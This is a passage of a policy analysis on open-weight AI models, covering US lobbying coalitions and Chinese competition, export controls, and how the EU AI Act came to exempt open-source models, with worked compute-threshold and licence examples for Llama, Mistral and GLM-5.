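| Hugging Face | Joined the AI Alliance and the EU position paper | Signed at once |
| Mistral | Its chief executive signed Mozilla's joint statement | Signed at once |
| Mozilla | Published the joint statement | Signed at once |
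| Andreessen Horowitz | Partners wrote to Biden against his executive order | Signed at once |
| Microsoft | Its president backed licences | Signed at once |
| EleutherAI, GitHub | Joined the EU position paper | Signed later |
| OpenAI | Its chief executive asked for a licensing agency | Signed later |
| Google | Absent from the AI Alliance's launch | Signed later |
| LAION, Creative Commons, Open Future | Joined the EU position paper | Did not sign |
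| Anthropic | Absent from the AI Alliance's launch | Did not sign |

Of the four big AI companies that Maginative noted were absent from the AI Alliance in 2023, only Anthropic did not sign the 2026 letter. Willison (2026) says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised it. Founding members of the Alliance also signed, including AMD, Dell, Intel and the Linux Foundation.

The coalition behind the 2026 letter was much more commercial than the one behind Mozilla's statement, with fewer non-profits and academics. No university signed the letter, and neither did the Center for Democracy and Technology or the Open Source Initiative, both of which had defended open weights in 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because individuals signed Mozilla's statement while organisations signed the 2026 letter, and European groups such as LAION had little reason to sign an appeal for American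 leadership.

Commercial interests explain much of the growth. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. OpenAI had released its own open-weight models in August 2025, so it now had a commercial interest in protecting them. Few of the new signers needed the 2023 campaigners to persuade them.

### The House report and the bills

In findings published on 20 November 2026, Garbarino and Moolenaar compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

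The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also describes a security problem that applies to any open model. An American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. NTIA's 2024 plan relied on closed models to give officials early warning, and five months is less than half the shortest lag Ball estimated that year.

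The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, rather than the general limits on open weights that a reader in 2023 might have expected this evidence to lead to. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the initiative among their 12 recommendations, along with an inventory of the AI components in software and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American model of the same strength would pose a similar danger if criminals downloaded it, but it would differ in who controls its training and whom American companies depend on.

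Members of Congress had already begun to write bills with the same aim. In testimony to a House committee on 30 June, Chilson (2026), who had also commented to NTIA in 2024, cited a draft of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. By early September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Congress was also considering the proposals to license or block the most capable models.

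The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for makers of business software, argued for open weights twelve days after the chairs' report. Its argument about lower costs, which Dille reported, complicates the case for excluding Chinese models, because low prices are a large part of their appeal. A law that protected access to all open models would also protect access to Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi.

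### What export controls can do

Export controls work best before a developer publishes a model, because training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can stop at a border or track to a data centre. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China recommended requiring licences for advanced chips bound for countries of concern, in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*. It also wanted Commerce to be able to restrict cloud access, since a Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. These controls can slow the next Chinese model and make it more expensive to serve to millions of users, but they don't remove models that have already been published.

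The government can also control a closed model, because its owner can switch off access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that they were unavailable for 18 days and argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models. That is plausible, because customers who have downloaded a model still have it after Washington issues an order.

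The Commerce Department could not have done the same to an open model. It could try to require American companies to get a licence before publishing weights, but it would have to change how it treats published information and probably defend that change in court.

Export controls have even less effect on weights that a Chinese company publishes. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the listing restricts only what Americans may send to the company, so they can still download and use its model. To prevent that, the government would need a different kind of rule, such as a ban on use by federal contractors. Large companies would probably obey such a rule, but criminals would not, and a small company might not know that a product it had bought contained a Chinese model.

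### How much of the openness dates from 2023

The answer depends on which part of the policy is in question. One part is that the federal government has not stopped Americans from publishing weights since January 2025. Trump's dislike of Biden's AI rules, the lack of any existing restriction and the difficulty of imposing one all made this likely. As an illustration, suppose it had a 95 percent chance with the 2023 campaign and a 90 percent chance without it. The campaign's share is then:

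1 − 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent

Active promotion needs a separate estimate because governments leave many technologies alone without promoting them. Suppose the US government had an 80 percent chance of promoting open models as events happened, a 40 percent chance without strong Chinese open models, and a 70 percent chance without the 2023 campaign. Chinese competition then accounts for 1 − 0.40 / 0.80, or 50 percent, of the chance of promotion, and the campaign accounts for 1 − 0.70 / 0.80, or about 12 percent. The estimate for China is higher because promotion came after DeepSeek and officials repeatedly gave competition as their reason.

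There is good reason to think the 2023 campaign had some influence on how US officials responded to DeepSeek. They could have decided that American weights were helping China and restricted them, as some senators wanted in 2023. The campaign had already developed a case for supporting open models instead, and people who knew that case helped write the Action Plan. But by 2025 companies with large commercial interests were making the same case, and they would probably have made it without the campaign.

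US support for open models is also less secure than the Action Plan suggests. Two months after the administration exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Support that depends on rivalry with China could reverse if officials come to believe that Chinese developers gain more from American weights than American companies do.

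## How the AI Act came to exempt open-source models

The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021 and legislators were going to pass some version of it, so developers of open models needed an exemption in the text. A committee of the European Parliament first wrote one in September 2022, almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament then denied the exemption to the most important open models, and in December 2023 negotiators restored part of it for those models.

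Two groups lobbied over that last change. A coalition of six open-source organisations published a joint paper in July 2023, and two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, worked through their national governments.

### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend the proposal with equal powers. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes up to three formal readings, with a conciliation committee if Parliament and the Council still disagree after the second.

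Most laws never get that far, because negotiators settle them in trilogues, which are informal meetings between a few representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The negotiators work from a table that sets the three institutions' versions side by side, with a column for the compromise. Any agreement is provisional until Parliament and the Council both approve it. The meetings are closed, so outsiders mostly learn about them from leaks.

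Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led for Parliament on the AI Act. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated for the governments and needed a deal they would accept. Governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law like this one if there are at least four of them. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had:

(68 + 84 + 59) / 448 million ≈ 47 percent

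France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country, of any size, to block the Act. Parliament also faced elections in June 2024, so a delay threatened the Act almost as much as a defeat.

### The drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on open source. It regulated finished AI systems according to their use, and most of its duties applied to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The rules did not cover a model by itself until somebody built it into such a system. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the Commission listed "pre-trained models" among the parts that other firms supply, and asked those firms only to cooperate as appropriate.

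The Council wanted to cover general-purpose AI directly. Its 2022 drafts defined general-purpose systems to include those released "as open source software", and applied many of the high-risk requirements to them. In August, Brookings (2022) warned that this would create legal liability for open-source models and undermine their development. GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper from October, asked the Council to delete the reference to open source and a clause that extended the requirements to pre-trained models. The Council kept both in the position it adopted in December, but it exempted research and development, which open developers welcomed.

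Parliament was more receptive. On 5 September 2022 its Legal Affairs Committee voted 17 to 1 for an opinion by Axel Voss, a German conservative, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) proposed that the Act should not apply to open-source AI systems until somebody put them into service or sold them, whether directly, as a hosted service or through paid technical support. The provider's duties would then pass to whoever put the system into service. The opinion was only advice to the two committees in charge of the Act, but it is the earliest official version of the exemption.

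Jordan Maris, then an adviser in Parliament, takes credit for the idea. In a comment under the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, he writes that he "was responsible for creating an exemption". In a conference talk, Maris (2025) said that some time before ChatGPT's release, as negotiations inside Parliament were coming to a close, he asked, "what about open source?" He may be overstating his role, since he now works for the Open Source Initiative and people like to claim credit for laws. But he told the story partly to admit a mistake, as he thinks he and his colleagues drafted the exemption too loosely. The date of the committee's opinion also supports his account.

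If Maris is right, the exemption began with an official who already liked open source. GitHub's paper came out six weeks after the committee voted, so it cannot have prompted the opinion. The Brookings article came out twelve days before the vote, probably too late to matter much. GitHub or Brookings may have spoken to officials earlier, but there is no public evidence of it.

### How Parliament widened and then narrowed the exemption

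By 23 March 2023, Parliament's negotiators had a much more detailed draft. It exempted "Free and Open Source AI components", meaning software, models and data, unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system, a banned system, or a system with special transparency duties, such as a chatbot or a generator of fake images. Developing components together, or posting them in an open repository, would not count as placing them on the market. Open-source developers would not have to help companies that later built on their work.

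Several of these provisions match requests in GitHub's paper, but this is weak evidence of influence because the wording came from earlier texts. GitHub had asked legislators to cover high-risk systems even when they were free, and to spare open developers any duty towards companies downstream, both times quoting text that Voss had already considered. It had also asked for a recital like one in the Cyber Resilience Act, a product-security law that the Commission proposed in September 2022. Parliament's draft copies that recital's description of commercial activity almost word for word. In both texts, for example, free software may count as commercial if its provider uses personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or its ability to work with other programs. The Commission wrote that description, although GitHub may have helped bring it into Parliament's draft.

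The sentence about repositories is better evidence of GitHub's influence. GitHub had asked for assurance that sites where people share code would not count as distributors of AI systems, and it had an obvious interest because it runs such a site. Even here the EU had a precedent, because its 2019 copyright directive had exempted open-source development platforms from having to filter uploads.

The draft also ended with a new sentence that denied the exemption to general-purpose models. In April, eight organisations wrote to Benifei, Tudorache, Voss and a fourth member of Parliament, asking them to delete it. All six members of the later coalition signed the letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), along with Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe. The organisations accepted that commercially deployed and high-risk systems should face requirements, but objected that the new sentence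 would also apply to non-commercial research models.

The negotiators changed only the sentence's terminology, from general-purpose to foundation models. Parliament's lead committees adopted the text on 11 May, and the full Parliament followed on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. A new Article 28b set requirements for every foundation model, including those under open-source licences.

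In *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, links the change to the launches of GPT-4, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and Google's chatbot while members were still working on the text. The group doubted that the exemption still covered anything that worked by itself, since most open AI was either a foundation model or interacted with people. It also noticed that Article 28b, which covered open foundation models, contradicted a recital that still said posting open components in a repository did not place them on the market.

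### The December compromise and the final law

The trilogues that autumn therefore began with a Parliament text that treated open and closed foundation models alike. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Spain at first made progress on a graduated approach that put stricter duties on more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

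The last round of talks began on 6 December and took about 36 hours over three days. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) repeats a Euractiv report, published on the second day, of a provisional deal. The deal put models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a higher tier for systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable models. It also exempted open-source models whose weights were public, though they would still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Any that reached the higher tier would have all of its duties.

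The Act became law in 2024 with the same basic structure. The main change for open models was in how the exemption was worded. The December 2023 text exempted them from the whole Act except for a list of duties, while the final version covers them but removes particular duties. It also specifies that the licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution.

| Text | Open-source systems and components | Open general-purpose models |
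|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No exemption | Outside the rules unless part of a regulated system |
| Council position, December 2022 | No exemption, apart from one for all research and development | Covered, with many of the high-risk requirements |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Components exempt unless part of a high-risk or banned system, or one with transparency duties | Not exempt; same duties as closed foundation models |
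| Compromise, December 2023 | Systems exempt, with similar exceptions | Exempt from some basic duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Final law, 2024 | As in December | As in December, with a definition of the licence |

### The coalition's July 2023 paper

Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published their joint paper on 26 July 2023, in response to Parliament's text and with the trilogues in mind. Their main complaint was that Article 28b was written as if every developer were a company with a product. It required a quality management system, for example, which needs a finished product to set standards for and staff who know the law. It also required developers to keep documentation for ten years, although a volunteer project may not last that long. Parliament wanted independent experts involved in testing, and the coalition feared this would mean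 hiring auditors for models that any expert could already download and examine.

They made five requests:

| Request | Result in the final law |
|---|---|
| Define "AI components" | Partly: a recital explains the term, but the binding articles do not define it |
| Do not impose duties on people for developing open components together or posting them in public repositories | Partly: a recital protects repositories to some extent, but publishing a general-purpose model can still bring duties |
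| Create an AI Office that coordinates regulators and involves open-source developers | Partly: the Act sets up an office inside the Commission and an advisory forum |
| Let the research exemption cover limited testing in real-world conditions | No: the exemption still excludes such testing |
| Put basic duties on all foundation models, and heavier ones only on those that are commercially deployed or pass a threshold | Mostly: the Act has two tiers, but open models escape some of the basic duties |

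The last request was the most important, and the result is close to it. After the deal, Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) called the Act's tiers "very similar" to the coalition's proposal. The timing is also consistent with the campaign having had influence, since Open Future had suggested two tiers in May and the coalition repeated the idea in July, before the trilogues reached the subject.

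But legislators could have taken the idea of tiered duties from elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already put extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU and made them assess "systemic risks", a phrase the AI Act later used. President Biden's executive order set a compute threshold in October 2023. The coalition had not suggested measuring compute, and it wanted commercial deployment to trigger the heavier duties, but the final law does not use that trigger. The coalition's paper passes the hoop test because its request came first, so it may have influenced the law, but nothing in the law's wording points to the coalition alone.

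EleutherAI and its partners also lost on the research exemption. They supported the Council's version, which would have allowed limited public demonstrations of experimental systems, but Parliament's version won. Parliament had excluded real-world testing because civil-society groups feared that companies would present commercial pilots as research.

The exemption for open models is harder to credit to the July paper, because the coalition had asked for open models to carry the basic duties on transparency and documentation, which well-run open projects meet anyway. Open Future complained in December that the compromise went "one step further". An open model could now be less well documented than a closed one, and a company could adopt an open licence to avoid paperwork without any commitment to openness. But in April the same organisations had asked Parliament to extend its exemption to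 general-purpose models. The December result therefore resembles their April request more than their July one.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The fullest public account of the start-ups' lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. It drew on research by two other lobbying watchdogs, LobbyControl in Germany and the Observatoire des Multinationales in France. The group argues that the two start-ups and the large American companies "captured" the making of the Act. That conclusion is unsurprising given the group's aims, but many of the facts it reports are specific enough to check.

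Mistral started in April 2023 and had 22 employees when, just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who was France's digital minister until 2022 and said at the time that Europe needed more regulation of AI. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, with representatives of Meta and Google.

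President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he could "say something one week" and see the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This is evidence of access, but Polu was describing his own influence and did not say the announcement concerned the AI Act.

Aleph Alpha met with German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. The officials included Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government at a cabinet retreat. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company urged officials to regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves.

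Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, close to the 77 percent that Wei and colleagues cite. The figure supports the general claim that companies had far better access than other groups, but it is weak evidence about these two start-ups. It covers every company, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it counts meetings with the Commission, whereas Mistral and Aleph Alpha did their most effective work in Paris and Berlin.

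The companies stated their aims publicly. In his November 2023 statement comparing models to the C programming language, Mensch said he supported binding product-safety law for applications and thought the original Act had struck a reasonable balance. He argued that rules for models would favour incumbents that could afford large legal teams. After the deal he told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", though he did not want it to force Mistral to disclose business secrets. Andrulis attributed significant late improvements to "a lot of work" but did not say whose.

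### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models. Mistral had been negotiating the agreement while lobbying to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

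The overlap weakens Mistral's argument that lighter rules would give Europe a champion independent of American companies, but it does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to want fewer duties and had argued for this since soon after its founding. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, stood to gain if Mistral's lobbying succeeded, and had asked for something similar. *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schranz, 2023) describes a 2022 letter from Microsoft to the Council's Czech presidency about general-purpose AI. That September, the Business Software Alliance, which Microsoft had helped to found, asked European start-ups to sign a letter calling for the Act to exclude general-purpose AI. A federation of small technology companies told its members not to sign, because the duties would then fall on them instead of on the large developers.

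Microsoft owned GitHub, so it had an interest in both lobbying efforts. The open-source community and large technology companies overlapped, but Schranz found that opponents of rules for open-source AI tended to present them as separate camps.

### The joint position of France, Germany and Italy

Officials from France, Germany and Italy met technology companies in October 2023 to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". The following month the three governments agreed on a joint paper, which Rinke described in the Reuters article *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". Breaking a code would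 bring no penalty at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

The code was to apply to small companies as well as large ones. An earlier plan would have bound only the major providers, most of them American, and The Decoder reports that the three governments feared this would make customers trust smaller European companies less. The governments therefore opposed the kind of division by size that the coalition wanted. Their demands also covered all foundation models, open or closed.

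Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably made the French and German positions firmer and more specific, but it may not have created them. The evidence for the companies' influence is good, because they had asked first and had met the people who decided, and the governments' distinction between applications and technology matches the one in Aleph Alpha's papers. But that distinction was common; IBM had used it for years, and the Commission's original proposal rested on it. Governments that wanted successful AI companies also had reason to protect them without being asked. Germany's economy ministry was already looking for ways to make itself "visible" in AI in April 2023, the month Mistral was founded. Italy joined France and Germany, although neither start-up was Italian.

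Some members of the open-source campaign were pleased with the result. Andrew Ng wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* that France and Germany had objected "with good reason". Other members had reason to be uneasy, because the coalition had asked for binding basic duties and the three governments wanted none.

### Which effort explains which result

The final Act puts binding duties on developers instead of the self-regulation the three governments wanted, but it contains much less regulation than Parliament had voted for. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that negotiators removed most of Parliament's obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left transparency rules for most models. Codes of practice, the governments' preferred instrument, have a smaller role, as companies can rely on them to show that they comply with the Act.

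The order of events supports the start-ups' influence on these lighter duties. Spain had been making progress, the three governments objected, and the Commission weakened the text within about a week. The governments had nearly enough votes to block the Act, so their objection was a credible threat, and no non-profit could make a similar one. Still, Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result since 2022, and the tiers already under discussion would have spared most models the heaviest duties. Suppose the lighter duties had a 90 percent chance with the start-ups' lobbying and between 45 and 70 percent without it. The share due to the lobbying is then between:

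1 − 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.22 and 1 − 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50

Mistral and Aleph Alpha thus explain a substantial part of the lighter duties, and much more than the coalition does.

The best explanation for the open-source exemption is that Maris and others in Parliament wanted it, and that open-source organisations then helped to fill in the details and keep it in the text. GitHub was doing this by October 2022. Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha cannot explain where the exemption came from. Mistral did not exist when the Legal Affairs Committee proposed it, and Aleph Alpha had little use for it because it sold access to its main models without publishing their weights. Of the two lobbying efforts of 2023, the coalition's is the better explanation for the exemption.

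Extending the exemption to general-purpose models in December 2023 probably took both the open-source organisations' campaign and pressure from three large governments. Parliament had refused the extension in the spring, when only the organisations were asking for it, and gave way after the governments had put the whole Act at risk. The governments had wanted relief for every model, but negotiators gave an extra concession only to open ones. They based it on the licence, as Parliament had done for open-source AI since 2022. During the talks, a source told Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo of Reuters that an exemption could be seen as a victory for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. This was true for a while of Mistral, which published its models' weights that autumn, but its most capable model of February 2024 was closed, so the exemption did not cover it.

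Maris later said that one or two companies had tried to use the exemption to avoid complying with the law. He singled out Meta for promoting a definition of "open source" that its Llama models could meet. He also said that when he started at the Open Source Initiative in 2024, a former colleague who had worked on the Act asked him what the term meant.

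## Which open models the AI Act exempts

The AI Act treats open-source systems and open-source general-purpose models separately. A model becomes a system once someone adds the parts people need to use it, such as a chat window. The exemption for systems removes very few duties, although it looks broad. The exemption for models removes three substantial duties, but only if the licence is permissive enough and the model does not pose systemic risk. Meta, the largest company in the 2023 campaign, gains nothing from this exemption for its Llama models.

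### Open-source systems

Article 2(12), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, takes open-source AI systems out of the Act altogether unless they belong to one of three groups:

- high-risk systems, such as some of those that border guards use
- systems that Article 5 bans, such as most software for reading employees' emotions
- systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots, which must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and image generators, which must mark their output as machine-made

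Closed systems outside these groups have almost no duties either. The European Commission estimated when it proposed the law that they would make up about 85 percent of all AI systems, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Article 2(12) therefore mostly frees open developers from rules that would not have applied to them anyway. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". It would matter more if legislators later added duties for ordinary systems.

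Article 25(4) contains a smaller exemption. A company that makes a high-risk system needs written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components, except those who publish them under an open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

### Open-source models

European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 54 adds a fifth for developers outside the EU. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) lift three of the five for open-source models:

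| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
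| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Legislators kept the two copyright duties because published weights show how a model is built but little about its training data. Under the copyright policy, a developer has to detect and respect data-mining opt-outs by publishers, artists and others. The training-data summary has to follow an official template. A volunteer project that scraped the web may find these duties harder to meet than the documentation requirements it is exempt from.

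Very small models are exempt from all five duties because they do not count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough minimum of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. The Commission raised this figure after a public consultation because its earlier examples included university and non-profit research models, which it decided were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

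### Systemic risk and the 10^25 line

The table's last column covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. For a standard language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process it and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

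Meta published Llama 3.1 in several sizes in July 2024. It trained the largest, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the next largest, comes out lower:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model is almost four times over the line. The smaller one could have trained on about 24 trillion tokens before reaching it.

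Developers also have to count the computing power they use for later fine-tuning and for generating training data that they keep private, including any data they discard. They don't have to count the computing power used to train another model whose outputs they use as training data. A company can therefore distil a very large model into a smaller one and stay under the 10^25 threshold, even though much of the smaller model's ability comes from a training run well over it.

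A developer has two weeks to tell the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This argument gets easier as a model ages, because the Commission compares it with the best models at the time rather than a fixed standard. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, a restriction that suits open models because users can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

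The case for exempting ordinary open models does not extend to the most capable ones, which lose the exemption. Legislators lifted the documentation duties because an open release already provides much of the same transparency. But publishing a model's weights does not test it for dangerous abilities or reduce the harm it could do, and the developer can't withdraw the weights if a test later goes badly.

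Some of the duties for these models are poorly suited to open release. Developers must protect a model against theft, which has little purpose once anyone can download it. They must also keep reducing its risks for as long as it is in use, although for an open model most of the useful work has to happen before release.

### Which licences count

The Act requires a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads these conditions:

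| Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Requiring credit to the original developer | Limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes |
| Requiring people who pass on the model to keep the same licence | Forbidding people to pass on the model |
| Checking users' identities, if this does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country | Requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users |
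| Proportionate safety limits on uses that pose a significant risk | Requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses |

The Commission allows a licence to set proportionate safety limits, so its test is looser in one respect than the Open Source Initiative's, which rejects any restriction on what people use software for. BLOOM's licence fails the Initiative's standard but might still qualify under the Act if the Commission found its limits on use proportionate.

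The model must also be free of charge, and indirect charges count. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support to get the model, or offers the model only through its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there. It also loses the exemption if it collects users' personal data, unless it uses the data only for security and makes no money from it. A developer can still give the weights away and sell technical support or a premium version as optional extras. Under the Act's *Recital 103*, posting a component in an open repository, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, does not by itself count as making money from it.

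### Llama, Mistral and a Chinese model

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The guidelines give almost exactly this clause as an example of one that disqualifies a model. The 405-billion-parameter model therefore does not qualify for the exemption because of both its compute and its licence, and the smaller ones do not qualify because of the licence alone. With Llama 4, in 2025, Meta went further and withheld the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU.

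Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits any use. The company has not disclosed how much data it used, but a model with 7 billion parameters would need well over 200 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Mistral also sells access to models on its own servers, but this doesn't affect the exemption because anyone can download Mistral 7B for free. The exemption does not cover the stronger Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, because its licence allows only research and other non-commercial use.

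Among Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, has the similarly permissive MIT licence. It has about 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token, so only those 40 billion count in the formula. Zhipu reports training it on 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

GLM-5 is exempt on that figure. But if fine-tuning and private synthetic data added 46 percent or more to it, the model would cross the compute threshold, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. The later Zhipu model that roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools is harder to classify, because a model that capable could pose systemic risk under the Act however little compute its training used.

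The guidelines leave it unclear whether another Chinese licence qualifies. Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 on terms that require companies to display the model's name if their product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The guidelines allow licences to require credit but reject restrictions that depend on the number of users, and this clause is a credit requirement that depends partly on the number of users.

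| Model | Licence | Training compute (FLOP) | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | User limit | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | User limit | About 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Undisclosed, far below 10^25 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | Non-commercial | Undisclosed | No |
| GLM-5 | MIT | At least 6.8 × 10^24 | Probably |
| Pythia 12B | Apache 2.0 | 2.2 × 10^22 | Probably too small to need it |

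The guidelines benefit EleutherAI, which had feared separate paperwork for every variant of Pythia. Even the largest Pythia model used less than a quarter of the compute in the Commission's rough minimum. The guidelines also treat everything a developer does after one large training run as work on the same model, so saved snapshots would not need separate paperwork.

Like Meta, Aleph Alpha gained nothing from the exemption for its main products, because it did not publish their weights. Chinese companies that took no visible part in the 2023 debate have gained from it. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and reports that the companies have begun to make money from open release. They can do this and keep the exemption as long as the weights stay free and any paid services are optional.

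### Objections to the exemptions

A common complaint is that the Act never properly defines "open source". Article 2(12) mentions free and open-source licences without explaining what they must allow, and Article 53(2) lists four freedoms without saying what limits a licence may put on them. The guidelines fill much of this gap for models, but they don't interpret the exemption for systems, and they don't bind developers or courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading, so a company that can afford to litigate, such as Meta, could still argue that a user limit is compatible with an open-source licence.

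Another worry is open-washing, or calling a product open-source while withholding what people need to study or reproduce it. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act's "narrow interpretation" of open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition of October 2024 requires developers to publish their training code and detailed information about their training data. The Act requires only a summary of the data, so a company can qualify for the exemption without letting anyone retrace how it built the model.

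Defenders of the exemption can answer that the guidelines already exclude Llama, the best-known example, and that companies gain little from open-washing. A company that earns the exemption saves some paperwork and the cost of a representative, but it still has to publish the summary. The public also loses little, since only regulators and business customers would have read the missing documents. The open-washing objection is stronger for companies that build on the models, because they lose more. A hospital supplier that builds on an open model can run its own tests on the model, but it can't recover the developer's test results or learn how the developer chose the data.

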